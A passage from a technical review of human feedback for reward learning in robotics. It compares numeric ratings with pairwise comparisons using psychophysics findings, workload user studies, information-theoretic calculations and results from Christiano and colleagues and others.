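$$R_n=F_{n-1}+(S_n-S_{n-1})+\alpha\,(S_{n-1}-S_{n-2})+\text{noise}$$

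The typical value of $\alpha$ was about 0.1. Suppose a rater sees an item with a true level of 5, then a different item, then the first item again. If the item in between is an 8, the expected response to the repeated item is $8-3+0.3=5.3$. If it is a 2, the expected response is $2+3-0.3=4.7$. Responses thus lean towards the previous item, which psychologists call assimilation, and slightly away from the item before that, which is a contrast effect. Experiments have repeatedly found both patterns.

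An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater tested whether these leanings are a bias in otherwise absolute judgements. If they are, weakening the previous item's influence should make people more accurate. The experiment used eight levels of loudness, each presented at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the sound switched between tone and hiss, the previous item had less influence but accuracy fell, which makes sense if people need the previous item as a reference. In a further test, Stewart and colleagues occasionally announced a wrong answer. When it was one step too high, the next response rose by 0.57 steps on average. The simple model predicts a full step, so people probably also used something older than the last item.

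When experiments changed the loudness of the whole set from one day to the next, the previous day's standard still influenced the responses, which is further evidence for a longer memory. Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that the model predicts which answer people give but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this greater accuracy when its parameters come from the individual responses, although it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later presented two experiments as evidence against relative judgement in such tasks. The sequence effects are well established, whichever explanation is right.

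A teacher who rates an agent has no announced answer to correct them. For this case, Stewart and colleagues assume that people use their own previous response instead. Ignoring the small term with $\alpha$, the error then carries over from one item to the next:

$$R_n-S_n=(R_{n-1}-S_{n-1})+\text{noise}$$

If a rater judged each clip against the previous one, one overly generous rating would raise all the ratings after it. If each judgement added an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the rater's standard would typically be off by 2 points after 100 clips, unless memory of earlier clips corrected it. In a simulation of ten items by Stewart and colleagues, removing feedback reduced the information about the current item from 1.23 to 0.73 bits and raised the influence of the previous response from 0.05 to 0.82 bits.

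For a reward model, this means that errors in successive ratings may not be independent, so averaging many ratings reduces the error more slowly than the usual formula for independent errors predicts. A researcher could occasionally show a reference clip with an agreed rating, which would serve the same purpose as the announced answer, but the teacher would then be rating new clips partly by comparing them with the reference.

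Having fewer classes does not remove the problem. Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong sequence effects when people only had to sort items into categories (*Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*). In a related experiment with high and low tones, people were accurate only when the previous tone determined the answer, for example when a tone was lower than one they already knew to be low.

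People also use extreme items as anchors, or reference points, for judging the rest. They identify the lowest and highest items best, partly because a mistake at the end of the scale can go in only one direction. In an experiment with three loudness levels, making the quietest tone even quieter caused people to confuse the other two more often, although those two had not changed. By analogy, one very bad attempt in a batch could make it harder for a teacher to tell two mediocre ones apart.

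### From tones to robot behaviour

None of these experiments involved judging an agent. A tone has a correct label, so researchers can count errors and calculate bits. *Three Psychophysical Laws* notes that for qualities without a physical measure, there is an objective criterion for how often judgements agree, but not for whether they are correct. Researchers therefore cannot infer from the figure of six or seven levels how many rating classes to use for a robot arm.

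Behaviour can also have landmarks that a tone lacks. The teacher can see whether the button goes down, and so knows whether an attempt failed without referring to the previous clip. The findings on tones are more relevant to telling failures apart from each other, or successes from each other, where no such landmark helps.

The experiments mostly used evenly spaced items that appeared equally often, whereas early in training a teacher may see forty failures and one success. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, point out that when the spacing is uneven, people need to know both the size of a difference and, from long-term memory, where the categories lie. They may still apply that long-term knowledge through relative judgements.

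Even the direction of the sequence effect may change. Judgements of a tone lean towards the previous tone, but the experiment with the virtual dog found a contrast effect: people gave the same step more positive feedback after bad behaviour than after good behaviour. That experiment changed the dog's record over two whole rounds, so it does not show what one preceding clip would do. To find out, a researcher could show the same clip to some teachers after a good attempt and to others after a bad one.

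### Where the claim about effort comes from

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, early methods learned directly from numerical rewards given by people, and two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. It was originally meant to infer the goal from qualitative feedback instead, such as a choice between two behaviours.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they had found it "much easier" for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, above all in simulated robotics and in tasks with no predefined reward, such as a backflip. They report this from experience and give no measurements. They report that each comparison took three to five seconds but give no time for ratings. In one experiment they trained on total scores instead of comparisons, but a program supplied the exact scores, so the experiment doesn't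 show how hard scoring is for people.

Their claim is also about consistency, which is not the same as effort. A teacher who clicks 7 for every decent attempt makes little effort and may be very consistent, while another who thinks hard about each clip may still give different numbers the next day. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that raters must remember their standard, which is also a point about consistency. When they discuss ease in making the case for human feedback, they say that interactive feedback is much easier to give than demonstrations, but they cite no measurement. That statement covers both ratings and comparisons, so it cannot support a preference for one over the other.

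The psychology makes it plausible that people compare trajectories more consistently than they rate them, since comparing doesn't require them to use a fine scale or remember a standard. User studies that recorded workload and time can show more directly whether rating also takes more mental work.

### When comparisons are hard

Comparisons also take effort, especially when the clips are long. Christiano and colleagues estimate that earlier methods, which compared whole trajectories, would need about ten times as much human time per answer as their clips of one to two seconds. Even shorter clips did not noticeably reduce the time per answer, which suggests that people need some minimum time to take in a pair and respond. Shortening clips can also remove context. In the video game Qbert, an agent trained on human comparisons failed to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of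 the game are confusing. The two clips usually begin in different situations, so the teacher has to separate the agent's performance from the advantages of its starting position. Christiano and colleagues assumed when fitting their model that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random, however large the difference between the clips.

Clips that look alike are difficult for two different reasons. They may be almost equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is easy to miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". In this model, the probability that a person prefers the first item is

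$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta+\beta\Delta)}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought. The attention multiplier $\beta$ is small when the difference is hard to notice, and $\eta$ is a tendency unrelated to value, for example towards the clip shown first. With $\eta=0$, a difference of 0.2 under full attention ($\beta=1$) gives a probability of 55%. So does a difference of 4 with $\beta=0.05$. The usual model for comparisons treats both as a small difference in reward.

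Collecting more answers does not remove this error, which can even reverse a ranking. Suppose attempt A presses the button cleanly, B presses it with a forceful thrust that leaves a faint scratch, and C resembles A but stops just short of the button. A is best and C is worst. Teachers compare each pair 100 times. They barely notice the scratch or the missing contact, so A beats B and C only 55 times each. The difference between B's thrust and C is obvious, so B beats C 90 times. Because every pair was compared equally often, the usual model ranks the attempts by total wins. It puts B first, with 135 wins to A's 110, although the majority was right about every pair.

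Thurstone had already allowed some items to be more ambiguous than others. He also saw that if every pair could have its own correlation, each new pair would add another unknown and the problem would have no solution. Xing similarly proves that, without further assumptions, a researcher cannot use choices alone to separate value from attention and default tendencies. If the researcher knows how much attention each answer received, the number of answers needed to tell which item is better grows with $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so halving the attention requires four times as many answers.

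Xing tested the model on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models. If the usual model were right, the log odds of A beating C (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) would equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. The votes departed from this rule by more than chance would explain, so giving each language model a single score cannot fully account for them. But such departures can also occur when people value several qualities, so the result does not prove that attention was the cause. A second dataset, on visual comparisons, recorded how long people took and where they looked. The response times contained information about the size of the difference that the choices lacked, so recording them could help a researcher tell a close pair from one with a hidden flaw.

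The model covers only comparisons, but a teacher who overlooks the scratch on the casing will also rate that attempt too high. Slow motion or a close-up of the contact would make the flaw easier to see, whether the teacher is comparing attempts or rating them.

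## What user studies found about the effort of rating

Researchers have asked teachers how demanding the work felt, timed their answers, and checked how well a robot learned from those answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines effort as the cognitive effort and time that feedback requires. This definition covers the first two measures, but the quality of the answers has to be measured separately.

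### How researchers measure effort

Most studies of reported workload use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Its six questions concern mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the answers, reversing the one about success so that a higher score always means more workload. Studies use different ranges, such as 1 to 5, 1 to 7 or 0 to 20, so the meaning of a score of 2 can vary between them.

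A NASA-TLX score is a human rating, so it has the same weaknesses as a rating of a trajectory, and someone who has tried only one kind of feedback has nothing to compare it with. Studies are therefore more informative when the same people try both kinds. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, found that cognitive load and perceived usability differ significantly between ways of teaching an agent, so the questionnaires can detect differences.

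Response time is a less subjective measure but only a proxy for mental effort. A teacher may answer faster because they have had practice or have stopped paying attention. Response time also includes the time spent watching the clip and using the interface.

### Five stars or a choice between two movements

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2022), Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people with little experience of robots teach a humanoid robot to play cup-and-ball. The robot holds a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string and has to swing the ball into the cup. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. The rating group watched one movement at a time and gave it one to five stars. The comparison group watched two movements in succession and chose the better one. The session ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

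The researchers expected comparisons to feel easier than ratings, but the average workload was 1.91 out of 5 for ratings and 2.06 for comparisons, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.70). The groups also did not differ significantly in how usable they found the system or how much they enjoyed the task. With 15 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 points less workload for comparisons to 0.6 points more, so a large advantage for comparisons is unlikely but a small one is possible. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that some participants did not want to admit that the task was demanding.

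Teaching took 389 seconds on average with ratings and 432 seconds with comparisons, again not a significant difference. The comparison group used the replay button more, playing each movement 1.14 times on average, compared with 1.02 in the rating group. This suggests that comparisons took slightly more work per movement, although the two groups reported nearly the same workload.

The robot learned much faster from comparisons. To find out whether this was due to the teachers or to the learning algorithms, the researchers replaced the people with two cameras that measured how far the ball passed from the cup. They ran each algorithm 30 times with these measurements:

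| Source of feedback | First catch, rating algorithm | First catch, comparison algorithm | Share of catches, rating algorithm | Share of catches, comparison algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Attempt 36 | Attempt 19 | 18% | 30% |
| Cameras | Attempt 24 | Attempt 28 | 25% | 19% |

With people, comparisons were significantly better on both measures. With cameras, both algorithms made their first catch at about the same time, but the rating algorithm made significantly more catches. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are much better at giving comparisons than ratings.

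The camera test suggests that the problem lay in the teachers' ratings, but it doesn't show what was wrong with them. The cameras gave the rating algorithm exact distances, while people could only choose among five levels. Early in training, when every attempt missed, a teacher might have given one star to both a near miss and a wild swing, hiding a difference the cameras would have recorded. A run with camera distances rounded to five levels would have separated the effect of the coarse scale from that of inconsistent teachers.

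Changing standards are another possible cause. In interviews, raters said they first gave high ratings when the ball came close to the rim, then reserved them for catches once the robot had succeeded. The paper's text puts the number of these raters at ten, but its table of interview results lists six who changed their strategy. The published test statistic (15.5) fits ten better, because the counts in the table would give about 7.1. Nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy. Two raters also said they gave better ratings to motivate the robot.

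The result is limited evidence about reward models, because the two algorithms use feedback differently and neither trains a reward model. The rating algorithm collects ten ratings, then moves towards an average of the ten movements that gives more weight to those with more stars. The comparison algorithm switches to the preferred movement after every pair. If a person's rating standard changes between two batches of ten, this should do little harm to the rating algorithm, but it could make a reward model trained on all the ratings at once less accurate.

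### Two classes, many answers

White and colleagues found that people rated clips faster than they compared them, the opposite of what the usual claim about effort predicts. Their 20 participants spent 30 minutes on each task, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. The clips showed a simulated robot and lasted one to two seconds. Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons.

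Much of this difference comes from having to watch a second clip. If the clips lasted 1.5 seconds and played one after the other, the second clip added 1.5 seconds to each comparison, which is more than half of the 2.6-second gap. But people got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0). Whether answers per minute or clips per minute matters more depends on how much the reward model learns from each answer.

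The questionnaire answers also favoured ratings. Participants found comparisons more demanding and difficult, felt more insecure and discouraged when giving them, and thought they had accomplished the task better with ratings. However, they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. The questions resemble those of the NASA-TLX, and the same people judged both methods, so the answers are easier to interpret than answers from two separate groups would be. However, White and colleagues report only medians and quartiles for these answers, without significance tests.

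The more serious limit is that participants had only two rating classes, "good" and "bad". The study therefore shows that a coarse label can be easier to give than a comparison, but it doesn't show the same for a precise rating, where people must distinguish a 6 from a 7. Kharyal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that ratings take less cognitive effort than preferences. They don't mention the number of classes, although their own paper is about ratings with more than two.

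White and colleagues also varied the number of classes from two to eight, but with one of the researchers as the only teacher and three runs for each number. The agent performed better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that eight classes are hard to use consistently because it is difficult to give each one a clear meaning. This is plausible, but the experiment measured the agent's performance, not the teacher's effort, and results from one experienced teacher are weak evidence for a general rule.

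### What a finer scale costs

In the button study by Yu and colleagues, a finer scale took almost no extra time, with 29 minutes 22 seconds for two labels and 29 minutes 56 seconds for ratings from 0 to 10. In a much larger experiment, where people rated films and product reviews instead of robots, very fine scales took longer.

Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, collected 12,847 ratings from 348 people who completed an online survey. Each person used four scales in random order: a "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars, and a slider with 100 points. For films, people had to remember what they had seen. For product reviews, they read the text and rated how helpful it was. The average times per item were:

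| Scale | Films | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Like" button | 3.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Thumbs up or down | 3.9 s | 15.5 s |
| Five stars | 4.1 s | 16.4 s |
| 100-point slider | 5.1 s | 17.1 s |

For both films and reviews, all differences between scales were statistically significant except the one between thumbs and five stars. Moving from thumbs to the slider added 1.2 seconds (31%) to the total time for films and 1.6 seconds (10%) for reviews. Sparling and Sen suggest that people first recall or take in an item and then rate it, so the choice of scale matters less when the first stage takes a long time.

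They also tried to measure mental load at a given moment with a second task. While people were rating, a button at the edge of the screen slowly turned red, and they had to click it. Someone concentrating hard on a rating should notice the change later. The average reaction time was 5.5 seconds with the "like" button, 5.9 with thumbs, 6.0 with stars and 6.1 with the slider. Only the "like" button differed significantly from the others, so this test gives no clear evidence that rating with a slider takes more concentration than rating with thumbs. Dragging a handle or typing a number takes longer than a click, which may account for part of the slider's extra time.

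People also got faster with practice, taking 12.5 seconds per item on the first page of ratings and 8.4 seconds on the fourth. A study that always presents the finer scale second could therefore make that scale look easier than it is. The survey rewarded both speed and accuracy, so people may have worked faster than they otherwise would have.

Wilde and colleagues provide evidence about the fineness of answer scales for robot trajectories, although their participants gave graded comparisons, not ratings. Participants watched pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink, which differed in the drink, the speed and the path. They answered either by choosing one video or "About Equal", or by setting a slider with 21 positions. Both methods required watching two clips, so they differed only in how finely people could answer.

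In two experiments, with 18 and 14 participants, people judged the simple choice slightly but consistently easier than the slider (p < 0.01). They did not find the slider significantly more expressive, although it is meant to let people show how strong their preference is. Each person answered only ten questions per method and rated the method's ease from 1 to 5, so the study gives little evidence about how tiring a slider would be over hundreds of answers.

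Nevertheless, a reward function learned from slider answers predicted participants' later answers significantly better than one learned from simple choices. In the main test, participants also gave those later answers with the slider, which may have favoured it. Participants' ratings of the trajectory that the robot finally chose did not differ significantly between the methods.

### Low workload with scales that teachers chose

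Kharyal and colleagues come closest to testing fine ratings of trajectories. Their participants used 4 to 12 rating classes, averaging 6.2 for a simulated arm reaching for a target and 6.6 for a one-legged hopping robot. The average workload was 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Mental demand and effort both scored 2.29, and insecurity scored 1.29.

The question about success contributed most to the workload score. Participants rated their own success at 4.86 out of 7, which becomes 3.14 when the scale is reversed. Without this question, the average workload score falls to 1.83. Participants found the work undemanding but were only moderately confident that they had done it well. This fits the idea that people struggle more with choosing the right number than with the effort of rating.

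The researchers added the questionnaire partway through the study, so the first three of the eight participants did not fill it in. The average score for each question is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that there were seven completed questionnaires. Some of the remaining five participants probably filled it in twice, once for each robot.

Several features of the study also made rating easier than it might be elsewhere. Participants could practise for as long as they liked, replay clips, and skip those they felt unsure about. If a clip was worse than anything they had already given the lowest rating, they could extend the scale downwards. For the hopping robot, participants didn't have to invent their own standard, because the instructions ranked behaviours from worst to best: falling over immediately, standing briefly, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row.

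The study by Kharyal and colleagues had no comparison group, so it supports the claim that rating can be easy, but not that it is easier than comparing. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similarly low workload for participants who compared vibration patterns, with an average of 3.71 on a scale from 0 to 20. If both studies' scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, the workload is about 17 for the ratings and about 19 for the comparisons. The people, tasks and interfaces differed, so the similar scores do not show that rating and comparing are equally demanding, but neither study supports the view that its own kind of feedback is unusually easy.

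### When comparing becomes tiring

Comparisons can also exhaust people. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study on personalising assistive robots for people with paralysis, tested several ways of finding out how users want a robot to behave. In one, participants were meant to compare all 153 pairs of configurations, but they completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit and became severely tired. When they described their wishes in their own words, they reported a lower workload on every NASA-TLX question.

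The 41 comparisons in 30 minutes took about 44 seconds each. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, 40 comparisons took less than 13 minutes including replays, or about 19 seconds each, and participants reported little workload. Participants in the study by White and colleagues made about 260 comparisons in half an hour. The number of answers is therefore a poor guide to how tired a teacher will be. It probably matters less than what they have to watch and how hard each decision is.

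The choice of pairs also affects the workload. *CRED* (2026) presents a method for deciding which trajectories to show and in which environments. Participants in its user study compared trajectories selected in three different ways. The median NASA-TLX score was 1.83 with the new method and 2.33 and 2.67 with the two alternatives. These gaps are larger than the difference of 0.15 between ratings and comparisons in the cup-and-ball study, although the scales may differ. The choice of pairs could therefore affect whether comparisons look harder or easier than ratings in a given study.

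The feedback method that users find easier does not always train a better agent, so a questionnaire alone cannot settle which feedback to collect. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users judged behaviours either in pairs or in groups, with 21 minutes for each method. They found pairs easier to use, but groups led to an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, and to better policies in seven of ten sessions. The study did not test numeric ratings, so it offers no direct evidence about them.

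### How scale, clip length and similarity fit together

The studies asked for different kinds of feedback and measured effort in different ways:

| Study | Feedback | Reported or measured effort | Time | Main limit for the question of precise ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindemith and colleagues | Five stars or comparisons | 1.91 and 2.06 of 5, no significant difference | 389 and 432 s in total | Different learning algorithms, no reward model |
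| White and colleagues | Two classes or comparisons | Comparisons more demanding | 4.3 s per rating, 6.9 s per comparison | Only two rating classes |
| Kharyal and colleagues | 4 to 12 classes | 2.05 of 7 | About one hour for the whole study | No comparison group, very few people |
| Wilde and colleagues | Slider or simple comparisons | Slider slightly harder | – | Graded comparisons, not ratings |
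| Sparling and Sen | Four scales, from "like" to 100 points | Lower load only for "like" | 8.5 to 11.0 s per item | Films and reviews, not trajectories |
| *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* | Comparisons | 3.71 of 20 | 19 s per comparison | No ratings |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | Questionnaire, comparisons or free text | Comparisons more demanding than free text | 44 s per comparison | No test of how fine a rating scale should be |
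| *CRED* | Comparisons, with trajectories selected in three ways | Medians of 1.83, 2.33 and 2.67 | – | No ratings |
| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Pairs or groups | Pairs easier | 21 minutes per method | No ratings |

The number of levels on the scale could explain why two classes felt easier than comparisons while five stars felt about the same. A teacher with two classes needs only one boundary, between good and bad, while five stars require four boundaries and ratings from 0 to 10 require ten. If each boundary adds a little difficulty, ratings should at some point become harder than comparisons. The results for the two sliders fit this idea, but nobody has located that point for robot trajectories. The two studies that compared ratings with comparisons also differed in their robots, clips and interfaces.

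In a direct test, the same people would rate the same clips with two, five and eleven classes and also compare the clips in pairs. The researchers would vary the order to separate practice from fatigue. Besides workload and time, they would need to measure how consistently each person judges the same clips, in case people cope with a finer scale by guessing.

The longer the clip, the larger the share of a rater's time that goes to watching rather than deciding. Suppose the arm's attempt lasts a minute and deciding takes three seconds for a rating and four for a comparison. One rating then takes 63 seconds, and a comparison of two attempts shown in succession takes 124. If a finer scale adds 1.6 seconds, as the slider did for reviews, the rating takes less than 3% longer. With clips of 1.5 seconds, the same delay would make the rating take over a third longer. With long clips, a rating therefore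 takes about half as long as a comparison, even on a fine scale, though it is not necessarily more consistent.

Similar clips slow down comparisons more than ratings, because a rater can give both clips the same number. In the study by White and colleagues, participants judging a simulated running robot took more than twice as long to make a comparison as to give a rating, which the researchers attribute mainly to pairs that looked very similar. In the cup-and-ball study, three people in the comparison group blamed mistakes on movements that were too similar.

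The problem probably grows as training progresses. Once the arm presses the button in almost every attempt, the remaining differences are small, so comparisons become slow and ratings cluster at the top of the scale. An "About Equal" answer makes such pairs easier, and the program that chooses the pairs can also avoid them. One method that Wilde and colleagues tested selects pairs that reduce the robot's uncertainty but are still easy for the person to answer. In their first experiment, with the same number of questions, slider answers to these pairs predicted people's later answers significantly better than slider answers to random pairs did.

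## Ratings and comparisons as training data

A slower answer can still be worth the teacher's time if the reward model learns more from it. A fair test of ratings against comparisons would therefore allot the same amount of the teacher's time to each. Many experiments instead collect the same number of each from a simulated teacher, which takes no time to answer.

### The comparison loss

A reward model trained on comparisons also predicts step rewards and adds them up, but it has no number to aim at. The program converts the difference between two predicted returns into a probability with the logistic formula given earlier. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual answer. If the teacher preferred $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$, the loss for this pair is

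$$L=-\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\log\Bigl(1+e^{-(\hat G(\sigma_1)-\hat G(\sigma_2))}\Bigr)$$

Christiano and colleagues sum this over all pairs except those the teacher could not compare. They count a tie as half a preference for each member of the pair.

Suppose the teacher prefers attempt A to attempt B. If the model predicts a return of 5 for both, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the predictions are 7 for A and 5 for B, and rises to 2.13 if they are swapped. Predictions of 107 for A and 105 for B also give 0.13, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two predictions.

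Gradient descent raises the step rewards of A and lowers those of B, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer. This probability is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 for the three pairs of predictions, and it cannot exceed 1. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the gap between rating and prediction, so a single extreme label can have a much larger effect.

The two losses also determine the size of a difference in return in different ways. If the teacher rates A at 7 and B at 4, the difference is three points. With comparisons, the size depends on how often the teacher's answers contradict each other. If the teacher prefers A three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is $\log 3\approx1.1$. If the teacher prefers A every time, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so something else has to limit it, such as the penalty on large network weights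 that Christiano and colleagues used. Consistent answers therefore produce a large fitted difference, whether A is far better than B or just easy to recognise as better.

### Information in one answer

A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, or 1.6 bits if the teacher may also declare a tie. A rating with $k$ levels conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1 bit for two levels, 2.3 for five and 3.5 for the eleven levels from 0 to 10. A rating from 0 to 10 can therefore convey more information than three comparisons without ties.

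Real answers carry much less information than these limits allow. A rating reaches its limit only if the teacher uses all the numbers equally often. If a teacher gives 40% of the clips a 7 and 40% an 8, and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine numbers, the limit drops from 3.5 to 2.2 bits.

Noise reduces the information further. Suppose the true returns have a standard deviation of 2 points and the rating noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is in the range the button study implies. If both follow a bell curve, a rating contains about 0.9 bits about the return. A comparison of two randomly chosen attempts contains about 0.4 bits about the difference in their returns, if it is as noisy as the difference between two such ratings. Noise therefore reduces the rating's advantage from a factor of three and a half to about two.

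### A budget of thirty minutes

At the average pace in the study by White and colleagues, a teacher gives 420 ratings or 261 comparisons in half an hour. Those ratings had only two classes, but a teacher could plausibly rate from 0 to 10 just as quickly, because the finer scale took almost no extra time in the button study.

Suppose also that the arm has learned two almost equally good ways of pressing the button, and the teacher spends the whole half hour on recordings of these two. With $n$ ratings, half for each way, and a noise of $s$ points per rating, the estimated difference has a standard error of $2s/\sqrt n$. With $n$ comparisons, the standard error is about $1.25\,\tau/\sqrt n$, where $\tau$ is the noise in the perceived difference. The second formula assumes the noise follows a bell curve and the researcher knows $\tau$.

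If the teacher's impressions of the two clips fluctuate independently, $\tau$ is 1.41 times $s$, or 1.84 points for $s=1.3$. If they are correlated at 0.5, as in the earlier example of a judge in a generous mood, $\tau$ is 1.3 points.

| Answers in 30 minutes | Noise per answer | Upper limit on information | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 ratings from 0 to 10 | 1.3 points | 1,453 bits | 0.13 points |
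| 261 comparisons, independent impressions | 1.84 points | 261 bits | 0.14 points |
| 261 comparisons, correlated impressions | 1.3 points | 261 bits | 0.10 points |
| 360 comparisons, independent impressions | 1.84 points | 360 bits | 0.12 points |

Ratings do better than comparisons only when the comparisons are slow and the impressions are independent, even though every row has more ratings than comparisons and the ratings' upper limit in bits is several times higher. A correlation of 0.21 between impressions is enough to make 261 comparisons as good as 420 ratings. At five seconds per comparison, the pace in the last row and the slow end of the range for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, comparisons are slightly better even with independent impressions.

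The calculation favours comparisons in one respect, because the two ways of pressing are almost equally good. If their true difference were twice the noise $\tau$, the teacher would nearly always prefer the same one, and estimating the difference equally well would take about five times as many comparisons, while the precision of the ratings would not change. Ratings are therefore better for measuring large differences, such as that between a clean press and a blow to the casing, and comparisons are better for telling close attempts apart, provided the teacher can see the difference.

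### When comparing beats scoring

Any two ratings also imply a comparison, but Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this makes ratings at least as good as comparisons only if the implied preference is as accurate as one that a person gives directly. They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) give revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

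The researchers randomly assigned the 100 workers in each task to give numbers or to compare items. In one task, workers either estimated how much of a box a circle filled or chose the larger of two circles. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and they counted a tie as half an error. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so for them the table gives the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other.

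| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in comparisons derived from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of an advertising slogan | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% |

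Direct comparisons were more accurate in six of the seven tasks, although the advantage was small in several. The exception was rating slogans for originality, clarity and relevance. This task is arguably closer to judging a robot's behaviour than estimating the size of a circle is, because the worker has to merge several qualities into one judgement.

The comparison tasks also took less time, for example 98 seconds instead of 181 for the circles, but these times are for the whole task. According to the 2014 paper, the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs, so if no question appeared in two pairs, workers gave half as many answers. The comparison version took 44% to 73% as long as the numeric version, so a single comparison may have taken about as long as a single number, or longer.

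To find out when the lower noise of comparisons outweighs the detail in numbers, Shah and colleagues calculated the error that the best possible method would make in the worst case. Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ answers, spread evenly over the items or over all pairs. With numbers, the average squared error per item is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in each number. With comparisons, it is $\sigma^2 d/n$ times a factor that depends on the noise $\sigma$ and on how far apart the items can be, but not on $n$ or $d$. Once there are enough answers, collecting more of them reduces both errors at the same rate, so the choice depends only on the noise per answer. The budget example behaves the same way, since a second half hour would shrink every standard error in the table by the same proportion.

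The theory does not determine where the dividing line is. In the 2014 version, if the item farthest from the average differs from it by one standard deviation of the noise, the factor for comparisons may be anywhere between 0.00002 and about 10,000. The researchers therefore recommend measuring the noise before choosing a format, by collecting some answers of each kind for items whose true values are known. For reward learning, this would mean starting with a task that already has a reward function.

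Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers, for the three tasks where this was possible. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with numbers. For pitch, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with numbers. For spelling, numbers had the lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the difference was far smaller than the stated uncertainty. Comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks, even spelling, where the rank correlation with the truth was 0.28 for comparisons and 0.13 for numbers. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger when someone only needs to pick the best of several attempts than when they need values that can be added up.

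These experiments estimated a separate value for each item, whereas a reward model generalises from one trajectory to another. The theory also treats the noise in separate answers as independent, but drift and differences between teachers violate this assumption for ratings.

### Simulated control tasks

Christiano and colleagues compared the two losses in their own system. In one version, a program compared segments of simulated robot movements. In the other, it supplied the exact total reward of each segment, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimizing the MSE. Both versions received 700 labels per task, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

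Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, although an exact total contains far more information than a preference. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably because the scale of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the totals hard to fit. Suppose a model predicts every total 10% too low. A segment worth 100 then adds 100 to the sum of squared errors, and a segment worth 5 adds only 0.25. Training therefore mostly reduces the errors on large totals, and the model may not learn the differences among poor attempts, which matter most early on. Dividing all totals by 100 would not help, because the ratio between the two errors would stay the same.

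In a second test, on Atari video games, they used 5,500 labels and averaged three runs. They also clipped the rewards, so the model effectively predicted only whether a reward was positive, negative or zero. Without large totals to dominate the loss, neither version was consistently better, though the two performed quite differently on individual games. This fits the explanation about scale. Clipping would not have suited the robotics tasks, where the size of the reward matters.

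The robotics result is little evidence about ratings from 0 to 10, because on a bounded scale no label can be twenty times as far from the middle as the others. But converting returns to a bounded scale can create the opposite problem. If most attempts are worth between 0 and 10 and a few are worth 100, ten equally wide classes put nearly all attempts in the lowest class, so the labels no longer distinguish between them.

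Makarov and colleagues, in a student project at Delft University of Technology, found the reverse of the robotics result. On the pendulum task, comparisons needed more labels than exact ratings to reach good performance. Adding labels reduced the variation between runs for noisy ratings but not for comparisons. Graded comparisons, in which the simulated teacher also indicates how strong the preference is, performed better and varied less than plain ones. The team averaged five runs per condition and reported the same pattern, though less clearly, for balancing a pole on a cart. The pendulum task is much simpler than most of the robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, which may be why fitting exact numbers caused no trouble.

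Metz and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025, with ten simulated environments and six types of feedback. They trained a reward model on ratings from 1 to 10 with the MSE loss, and another on comparisons with the logistic loss. The other four types were demonstrations, corrections of a given segment, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description assigns a value to a group of similar states and actions, such as all moments when the gripper touches the casing. The simulated teacher calculated this value by averaging the true step rewards in the group.

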